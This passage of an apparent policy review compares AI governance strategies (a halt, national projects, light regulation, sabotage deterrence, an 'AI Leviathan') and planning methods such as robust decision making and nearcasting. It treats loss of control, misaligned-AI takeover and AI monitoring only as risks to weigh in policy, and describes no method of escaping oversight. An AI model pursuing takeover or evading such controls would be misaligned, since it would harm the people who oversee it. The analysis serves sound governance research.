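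But defence would have to stay ahead in every field that matters, and Barnett and Scher doubt that it can. They are especially worried about biological weapons, which may be much easier to make than to stop. The threats that can deter nuclear powers would not deter a terrorist who wants to die. If AI spread widely, many such people could have access to it, and a single failure of defence might kill millions.

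Supporters of defensive acceleration could strengthen the defences by, for example, having companies screen every order for synthetic DNA, or having AI monitors look for dangerous activity and then erase what they had seen. These measures might well help, but they would need far more government involvement than "light regulation" suggests. Convergence Analysis adds that it isn't always clear in advance which technologies are defensive. An AI that finds flaws in software is useful both to the company that wrote it and to anyone who wants to break into it. It therefore thinks defensive acceleration may work better alongside another theory, such as a moratorium, than alone.

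Barnett and Scher call their version of this world "Light-Touch" and consider it close to the present one. They expect it to end once private companies have systems that matter to national security, because governments will intervene. They see three ways it could end without disaster. One actor might gain a decisive advantage and impose control over everyone else's AI, democracies might build defences good enough to make other countries' AI harmless, or governments might agree on verified limits. Only the second outcome keeps the light-touch approach, since the others become national leadership or an international agreement.

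Up to a point, a world with many developers seems the easiest one to change, because nobody has committed to anything permanent. But a government that can close a data centre still cannot recall a model that a million people have downloaded. If such a model could help build superintelligence, governments might no longer be able to impose a halt.

### An AI Leviathan

Convergence Analysis uses the name "Leviathan" for a single AI system, or an agency aided by AI, with the power to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people could escape a war of all against all only by submitting to a sovereign. The first country to develop transformative AI might set up a Leviathan alone, as Bertrand Russell wanted America to do with the bomb. Or several countries might create one together because they feared what would happen if they kept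 competing.

Such a body would solve the enforcement problem that makes a halt difficult. It could watch far more places than human inspectors could, and no government could defeat it. It might also leave people alone in most respects. A Leviathan that only prevented dangerous AI would be much less oppressive than a world government that set taxes and ran schools.

The main objection to the Leviathan is that a mistake in its design could last forever. Suppose its founders tell it to prevent anyone from running an AI above a certain level of ability. Fifty years later, scientists have a system that exceeds the limit but could cure dementia, and they have proved it safe. If nobody can change the rule, the Leviathan will block the cure for as long as the Leviathan exists. The founders could let people change the rule, and the economist Samuel Hammond has argued for a "bounded leviathan" that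 stays under human control. But then anyone who took over the amendment process, by bribery or threats, would control the Leviathan.

Convergence Analysis proposes that people should not risk building a Leviathan if the first transformative AI is more likely to have bad goals than an ordinary moratorium is to succeed. The test should compare the chance of bad goals with the chance that a moratorium fails, not the chance that it succeeds. If there is a 40 percent chance of bad goals and a 30 percent chance that a moratorium succeeds, the proposed test counts against the Leviathan, even though the Leviathan would have up to a 60 percent chance of working, twice that of the moratorium. Even the corrected comparison leaves out that governments might survive a failed treaty and try again, while a Leviathan with bad goals would not give them another chance.

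Convergence Analysis also concedes that the plan leaves out most of what matters, including who should build the Leviathan, when to give it power and what humanity's collective interests are.

### What the ratings measure

Barnett and Scher rate their four scenarios for the risk of four disasters.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
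| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threatened sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements of a halt that works. The low rating for war, for example, depends on broad agreement among governments. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has written that countries enforcing a moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Such a strike could start a war if the data centre belonged to a nuclear power. The table also doesn't rate how likely each scenario is, although Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt.

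The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, compares a wider range of options in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues. The paper outlines nine strategic visions, or broad views of how to get through the transition safely. They differ in how far governments are involved, how many projects develop advanced AI and how the great powers deal with one another. The researchers rate each vision red, yellow or green for feasibility and for its effect on three risks: a takeover by misaligned AI, a war arising from competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. They label these ratings "subjective".

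That label matters because readers can mistake a coloured table for measurements. A green cell records the judgment of four researchers at one institute, and another team could fill in the same table differently without being wrong. The choice of columns also affects the result. Delaney and colleagues do not count terrorism among their three main risks, but Barnett and Scher include it in their table, and misuse is one of the worst problems with having many developers. Other things being equal, a world with many developers should therefore look better on the institute's criteria than on MIRI's. A halt should look worse on the institute's criteria, because feasibility counts against it.

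Which of two plans is better can depend on how feasible they are. In a hypothetical example, a successful halt leaves a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, but a failed attempt leaves a 40 percent chance because it wastes time and goodwill. A more modest plan that governments would certainly adopt leaves a 30 percent chance. If the attempt at a halt has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, its overall risk is 33 percent, and the modest plan is better. With a 30 percent chance of success, the risk falls to 29.5 percent, and attempting the halt is slightly better.

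Delaney and colleagues also identify the factual disagreements behind people's preferences, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change the balance of power between states. The difficulty of alignment also matters. Someone who expects alignment to be easy has less reason to want a halt and more reason to fear what a government might do with an obedient superintelligence. People who think alignment could take fifty years would see little value in a one-year lead.

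### Which theories describe a lasting order

The AI Leviathan is the only one of the six that people would design to be permanent from the start. National leadership could also last if the winner used its lead to stop everyone else from catching up; otherwise, the lead would only give it more time. A joint project could last if its members kept their monopoly and continued to trust one another. All three would then be singletons in Bostrom's sense, with a machine, a government or a council of governments as the single authority.

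Defensive acceleration is the only theory that offers a lasting order without a singleton. Its weakness is that every new weapon needs a new defence, so the world is secure only as long as the defenders keep up.

Halts and threats of sabotage mainly gain time. A halt could last for decades and is meant to end when people have learned enough. Threats might stop working within a few years if research became faster or easier to hide, so governments that rely on them would need to use the time to negotiate something better. Barnett and Scher hope that a stand-off could lead to an off switch, and that even a national project might change course and help enforce a halt once its leaders saw how dangerous their work was.

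A government that adopts a theory of this kind needs another one for when the time runs out. If researchers learned how to align a superintelligence during a twenty-year halt, governments would still have to decide who may build the first one. If they could not agree, the race would resume with better chips. Governments might find it easier to decide this in the treaty that starts the halt, while no country can yet go ahead without the others.

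## What end-state descriptions can and cannot tell policymakers

Negotiators would have to choose the terms of such a treaty long before anyone knew what the world would be like when the halt ended. Descriptions of possible end states cannot remove that uncertainty, but they can show what a plan assumes, help officials find policies that do acceptably well in many different worlds, and suggest which events to watch for.

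### Finding what a plan takes for granted

RAND developed a method for the first of these uses while helping the American army plan for the next thirty years, just as the Cold War was ending. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, present it as a tool for improving an existing plan rather than writing a new one. It has five steps:

1. List the plan's important assumptions. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly should it prove false.
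2. Find the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could break within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, meaning events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption less likely to fail (or more likely, if its failure would be welcome).
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

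In his 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar describes the most important assumptions as "load-bearing".

The second step is to ask what could happen, which is easier to answer than what will happen. To get officers and analysts to think beyond current trends, Dewar and colleagues asked them to imagine waking after thirty years asleep. They had to work out what the army should be doing in that future, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed what they thought might change. A finance ministry could run the same exercise for AI in an afternoon. An official who woke in 2056 might ask whether most people still earned a living by working, and whether any government could switch off the most powerful AI systems.

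In the plan where America stays a year ahead until China agrees to mutual inspections of data centres, one load-bearing assumption is that Chinese companies need at least a year to copy an American breakthrough. Theft or distillation could make that assumption false. America could shape events by guarding its models better, and could hedge by drafting inspection terms worth signing even if the two countries were level. The signpost would be a Chinese company catching up within months.

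DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model four months after its release, but one case may not be conclusive. Dewar and colleagues describe a similar problem with a future in which the United Nations replaces America as the world's policeman, where a single UN intervention would not show that this had happened. Officials should therefore decide in advance how many quick copies would persuade them against the plan. Otherwise, its supporters can dismiss each new one as an exception.

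Dewar and colleagues admit that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works. They judge theirs by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test because people can find a method useful even if it doesn't work. The first two steps are still worth doing, because assumptions are hard to debate until someone writes them down.

### Searching for robust policies

In April 1982 a British fleet set out to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina. Some researchers at RAND built computer models of warfare, and sceptical colleagues challenged them to predict how the fighting would go. The modellers declined, saying that their models offered insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered what use that insight was if nobody trusted the models to predict anything.

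In robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed later, even an unreliable model can help planners find the conditions under which a policy would fail. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) describes the method's aim as "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions".

Officials and analysts begin by agreeing on their goals, the available policies, the main uncertainties and how these affect one another. The analysts then use a computer to test each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for what the failures have in common, such as high fuel prices combined with slow growth. They also compare the policies' trade-offs and use the findings to design better ones. They repeat the cycle until the decision-makers settle on a robust strategy, according to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*.

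In an early application, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared four approaches to greenhouse gas emissions: a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, both, and neither. They used a model with 30 uncertain inputs to generate 1,611 futures. All of them reproduced the historical record from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Combining the tax and subsidies performed well across these futures, so a government could choose that policy without first deciding which future was most likely.

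AI policy analysts have less data and theory to draw on than Robalino and Lempert, who had fifty years of data and a reasonable theory of how firms adopt new technology. Nobody has a comparable model of how governments would behave around a superintelligence. Analysts could simulate a million futures, but if people kept control of AI in all of them, analysts still couldn't tell how a policy would fare if people lost control. AI strategists therefore mostly ask experts to judge policies against a handful of scenarios, and the choice of scenarios can determine the result.

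### How the choice of worlds can decide the policy

In this invented example, a government can race to build the most advanced AI, hedge by dividing its money between research, security and diplomacy, or focus on spreading existing AI through its economy. The table scores each policy from 0 to 10 in three possible worlds. Regret, in brackets, is how far a policy's score falls below the best score in that world.

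| Policy | World 1: fast progress, hard to copy | World 2: fast progress, easy to copy | World 3: slow progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 10 (0) | 2 (4) | 1 (8) | 8 |
| Hedging | 7 (3) | 6 (0) | 6 (3) | 3 |
| Spreading existing AI | 0 (10) | 5 (1) | 9 (0) | 10 |

A common rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Under this rule the government would hedge, because hedging would never leave it more than 3 points short of the best it could have done.

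Now suppose the planners leave out World 1 because they think it is far-fetched. The largest regrets become 8 for racing, 3 for hedging and 1 for spreading existing AI, so spreading wins. The planners have changed the result by dropping a scenario, without learning anything new about AI, and a minister who sees only the final recommendation could not tell that it depended on this choice.

The policy an official picks also depends on the decision rule. A cautious official who picks the policy with the best worst score would hedge whether or not World 1 was on the list. An official who picks the policy with the highest average score would also hedge if all three worlds were listed, because hedging averages 6.3 points and spreading averages 4.7. But if the planners wrote three versions of the slow world, each with the same scores, spreading would have the higher average, 6.4 to 6.2. Averaging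 gives a world more weight for each extra version of it, as if that world had become more likely.

An official can guard against this by asking how likely World 1 would have to be to change the decision. If the other two worlds are equally likely, spreading has the highest expected score when the chance of World 1 is below 12.5 percent, hedging when it is between 12.5 and 60 percent, and racing when it is above 60 percent. The official then doesn't need a precise forecast, because two advisers who put the chance at 20 and 50 percent should both recommend hedging.

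Real planners can make the same mistake as those who left out World 1. When the British health department dropped the scenarios with less capable AI, it may also have dropped the worlds in which its plans would look worst. The Centre for Future Generations decided not to assign likelihoods to its scenarios, but after analysing what they have in common, it concludes that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". Some independent evidence supports this conclusion, such as the language-learning company Duolingo requiring its teams to show that AI cannot do a job before they hire a person. The agreement among the Centre's five scenarios is much weaker evidence, because the same team selected them all.

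### Policies that help in several worlds

The Centre for Future Generations has also carried out one of the few searches for robust AI policies. *AI Preparedness* describes how the centre started with more than forty proposals for Europe. Evaluators rated each for urgency, political prospects, difficulty and performance across the centre's five scenarios. They also rated their confidence in recommending each proposal and voted for their ten favourites. The centre kept twenty, including hiring AI experts into government at close to private-sector pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure against hackers, and merging Europe's fragmented capital markets.

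The explanations are more useful than the ratings because a reader who disagrees can say which judgement is wrong. For example, the centre thinks better access to capital would be critical if a few companies dominated AI or if America and China were in an arms race, but less urgent if progress plateaued.

The centre also warns governments against adopting only some of the measures, because "missing components undermine the whole". If that is true, the portfolio is less robust than the individual measures. If each of the twenty measures had an independent 90 percent chance of adoption, Europe would have about a 12 percent chance of adopting all of them. A plan that suits every future of AI can still fail if the 27 member states cannot agree on one part of it, such as bankruptcy law.

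Policies can also be compared across theories of victory. Delaney and colleagues do this with their nine strategic visions and find that better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of them. This makes sense, because a leading state wants to protect its lead, a coalition wants to keep its models from criminals, and a halt would be pointless if thieves could continue AI development with stolen software. The most likely exception is deterrence by sabotage, which requires rivals to be able to break into one another's projects.

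A larger American lead over China does not have such wide support. Delaney and colleagues write that it "looks less valuable" in visions meant to preserve an international balance of power. They don't claim that a lead would do no good, but an official who can't decide between the visions has a strong reason to spend money on security now and a weaker one to spend it on extending the lead.

Some policies are robust because they help in different ways in different worlds. Convergence Analysis quotes Anthropic's explanation of its plan to find better techniques for making AI safe and better ways of measuring how safe it is. If safety turns out to be easy, the measurements will show that the systems are safe. If it is impossible, the failure of the techniques will be a warning, and the measurements will help convince other people of the danger. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because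 it also justifies building the systems to be measured. A critic could accept that the research is robust but deny that the company needs to train ever more powerful models to do it.

Other policies depend on which world people are in. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, an online study, compares three major plans by how soon advanced AI might arrive and how hard it might be to align. Supporters of different plans can use this kind of comparison to see which of these two questions they should be arguing about, but not to determine which plan is best.

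### Signposts and triggers

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to set explicit triggers for reconsidering their plans. They suggest two such triggers, which are AI systems completing weeks-long software projects without help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, officials who had been planning for slow progress would need to reconsider.

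The second trigger is hard to measure. If AI writes nearly all the code at a laboratory while people choose every research question, it could be said to have automated most of the work or little of it, depending on how those tasks are weighted. The companies also hold most of the relevant data and may not want regulators to see it. Dewar and colleagues warned about signposts that somebody has a reason to misrepresent, and this may be one. Sarma and colleagues suggest standard measurements that laboratories could share with governments or independent evaluators.

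Sarma and colleagues would tie security policy to AI capabilities and jobs policy to economic effects. They think support for research should continue regardless of capabilities, economic effects or forecasts, because training scientists and building data centres takes years.

A government that waits for unemployment to rise before acting may be too late. Retraining schemes and portable benefits take years to legislate and set up, so governments need to create them early and expand them when there is evidence that unemployment is rising.

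The right moment for a trigger depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a government needs two years to build a benefits system and wants it ready when AI can complete projects that take a person 2,000 hours, or about a year of work. If the length of project AI can complete doubles every six months, the government must start when AI can handle 125-hour projects. If it doubles every four months, the government must start when AI can handle 31-hour projects, which take a person less than a week. The danger would still look remote then, so the expense would be hard to justify.

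Sarma and colleagues also caution against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay hard for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think people will dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and that the right response will depend on circumstances nobody could foresee. This is a fair point, but officials could easily ignore a trigger that only obliges them to reconsider. A legislature could leave the decision to the minister but require an announcement within thirty days of either a change of policy or the reasons for keeping the old one.

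The language models that drafted most of this review came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, companies that such policies would affect. The researchers checked every reference and found no sign that the models' errors favoured one side, though they accept that the models might share blind spots. The recommendations are mostly sensible and come with reasons readers can assess. But when the text appeals to "experience", as in its argument against trip wires, readers should check whether it gives an example.

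### Probabilities and the effects of policy

Scenarios do not come with probabilities, and forecasters may not be able to supply them. Convergence Analysis cites a tournament on existential risks in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together subject experts and forecasters with excellent records on shorter-term questions. Participants exchanged thousands of forecasts over several months and had incentives to persuade one another, but at the end the experts still gave much higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than the forecasters did.

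A table of scenarios also leaves out how policies on AI can change which world arrives. In the invented example, if the chance of World 1 is 10 percent and the other two worlds are equally likely, spreading existing AI has an expected score of 6.3, slightly better than 6.1 for hedging. But if spreading it brought AI companies enough revenue to speed up their research, the chance of World 1 might rise to 30 percent. The expected score for spreading would then fall to 4.9, and hedging would be clearly better.

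Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts to deal with this problem, such as how the arrival date of AGI would change under different levels of investment or after a diplomatic agreement. The questions need careful wording. Suppose forecasters say there is a 30 percent chance of a serious AI accident if Congress passes a strict safety law, and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. This difference could arise even if the law does no harm, because Congress may be likely to pass it only if AI has already become alarming. A legislator needs to know what the chance would be with and without the law if a coin toss decided whether it passed. People find that question harder to answer, and a single outcome can't settle it afterwards.

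### Working backwards and starting from today

A description of an end state also lacks a route. Planners have two common ways of looking for one.

Backcasting starts with a future somebody wants and works back to the present. The Canadian researcher John Robinson introduced the term in 1982 for energy planning, where forecasts of demand tended to extend existing habits and so made large changes look impossible. For AI, a planner might begin with a world in 2040 in which rival governments can verify one another's large training runs. If verification depends on special features in the chips, the data centres must have those chips by the late 2030s. Manufacturers would need a tested design several years earlier, so engineers might have to begin now. Backcasting is useful for finding slow steps like these, which have to start before a crisis even if the treaty itself is negotiated during one.

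A chain of steps needed to reach an end state can look like a plan even when nobody has a reason to take them. A planner can write "the great powers sign a treaty in 2034" as easily as "engineers test the chip in 2031". For each step, a reader should ask who would have to act and why they would want to.

Holden Karnofsky proposed nearcasting in 2022 as a way to study AI strategy. The analyst assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, and asks what people should do. The analyst can't rely on a future breakthrough or a world government. Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma that was close to building transformative AI, and worked through how it might try to align the system with techniques that were already known or nearly so. An analyst who applied nearcasting to verification would assume that inspectors had only satellite photographs, records of chip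 sales, visits and whistleblowers, and would have to say what the inspectors could miss.

Analysts can use nearcasting without believing that transformative AI will arrive next year. It is useful for that case, which leaves the least time to prepare, and they can repeat it as the technology changes. But a nearcast becomes less reliable the longer transformative AI takes to arrive. One from 2019 would have been little help in planning for language models that write most of a company's code.

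The methods complement each other. Nearcasting could show that today's inspectors would probably miss a training run spread across many small sites, and backcasting could show when engineers would have to start work on a remedy. Neither could show whether governments would agree to use the remedy.

### Whether scenarios improve decisions

People have recommended scenario planning for more than half a century, but there is little experimental evidence for it. The best-known example in its favour, Shell's preparation for the 1973 oil shock, had no control group. Four experiments with control groups give some idea of its effects.

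| Experiment | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meissner and Wulf, 2013 | Management students used scenario planning or conventional planning tools | Scenario planning reduced the effect of how a problem was worded, and students thought better of their decisions |
| Phadnis and colleagues, 2015 | Experts judged long-term investments with the help of scenarios | A single scenario moved them towards whatever did well in it. Several made them prefer flexible investments |
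| Gong and colleagues, 2017 | People chose how to manage a fishery, using software that showed either scenarios or a forecast | Those who saw scenarios chose robust strategies more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases |
| Goodwin and colleagues, 2019 | People used past sales to forecast demand and set production, some with optimistic and pessimistic scenarios | Scenarios could make both the forecasts and the production decisions worse |

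The fishery experiment is the most relevant to the claims for robust decision making. It suggests that scenarios can change people's choices in the intended direction, though Lempert, who helped to develop the method, was one of the researchers. Whether those choices were better depends on how much weight the worst cases deserved. The production experiment suggests that vivid stories about the best and worst cases can distract people from past data when those data are a good guide.

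These experiments used short tasks, and none followed a government for years to see how its decisions turned out, so they do not show that scenario planning would improve AI policy. They suggest that considering several scenarios makes people more cautious and more interested in flexibility, which helps only when the future is as uncertain as the scenarios imply. AI's future is probably that uncertain, but holding a scenario workshop is not evidence that the resulting policy is sound.

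Better evidence would be inexpensive to collect. A government could give the same AI policy problem to forty teams of officials and randomly assign half of them to use scenarios. Judges who did not know which teams had used scenarios could then introduce an unexpected event, such as the theft of a model, and compare how well each team's plan coped. This trial would have a control group, though it would still measure performance in an exercise rather than in the real world.

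### When one world demands an early commitment

Critics can argue that robust policies lead to half-measures, and some AI policies may be useless unless they are carried out in full. For example, a halt that leaves out one country with enough chips might only determine who builds superintelligence first.

The invented example hides this problem because hedging scores 7 in World 1, which is right only if a partial effort gains most of the benefit of a full one. If second place is nearly worthless there, and hedging scores only 1, its largest regret rises to 9. The largest regret is still 8 for racing and 10 for spreading, so the rule now selects racing, the most extreme of the three policies. But every policy is terrible in at least one world, so none is robust. If the other two worlds are equally likely, spreading has the highest expected score when the chance of World 1 is below about 35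 percent, racing has the highest when it is above that, and hedging never does. The government would have to judge how likely World 1 is and accept that it might be badly wrong.

Searches for robust policies can also remove commitments of this kind before a minister sees them. The Centre for Future Generations says it favoured measures that are robust and politically achievable over those that suit only one scenario or would be hard to pass. That is a sensible way to write a list Europe might adopt, but a measure that is vital in one of the five scenarios and wasteful in the other four would be unlikely to make it. The centre's twenty measures do include tools for verifying international agreements, but it places them under long-term positioning, although they might be the most urgent of the twenty in a world that needed a halt within five years.

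Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against preparing early for the shortest timelines. If AI arrives soon and governments are unprepared, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared will have paid early for evaluators and technical staff who are useful anyway. But money spent on a speculative danger is not available for present ones, and badly designed rules could entrench the largest companies. An appeal to catastrophe can also justify almost any expense, so governments need some other basis for deciding when to stop spending.

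Governments have sometimes made large commitments before they knew how events would turn out. In 2020 the American government paid for the manufacture of several Covid vaccines before trials had shown which of them worked. It promised up to $1.2 billion for AstraZeneca's, which American regulators never authorised. The policy was still good, because the factories were slow to prepare, many people would have died if the government had waited, and the worst result of backing a failed vaccine was wasted money.

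Commitments on AI do not always have such a limited downside. Verification tools that nobody uses would waste money, as a failed vaccine does, but a race to superintelligence might provoke a war or produce a system nobody can control, and a permanent global authority might be impossible to remove. An official considering a costly early commitment should therefore ask which parts of it are slow to build and which would be hard to undo. A government that thinks it might need a halt could fund tamper-resistant chips and train inspectors this year, then decide later whether to halt. It would also have to estimate the last date on which a halt could still work, because even a robust policy would commit it to going ahead if that date passed unnoticed.
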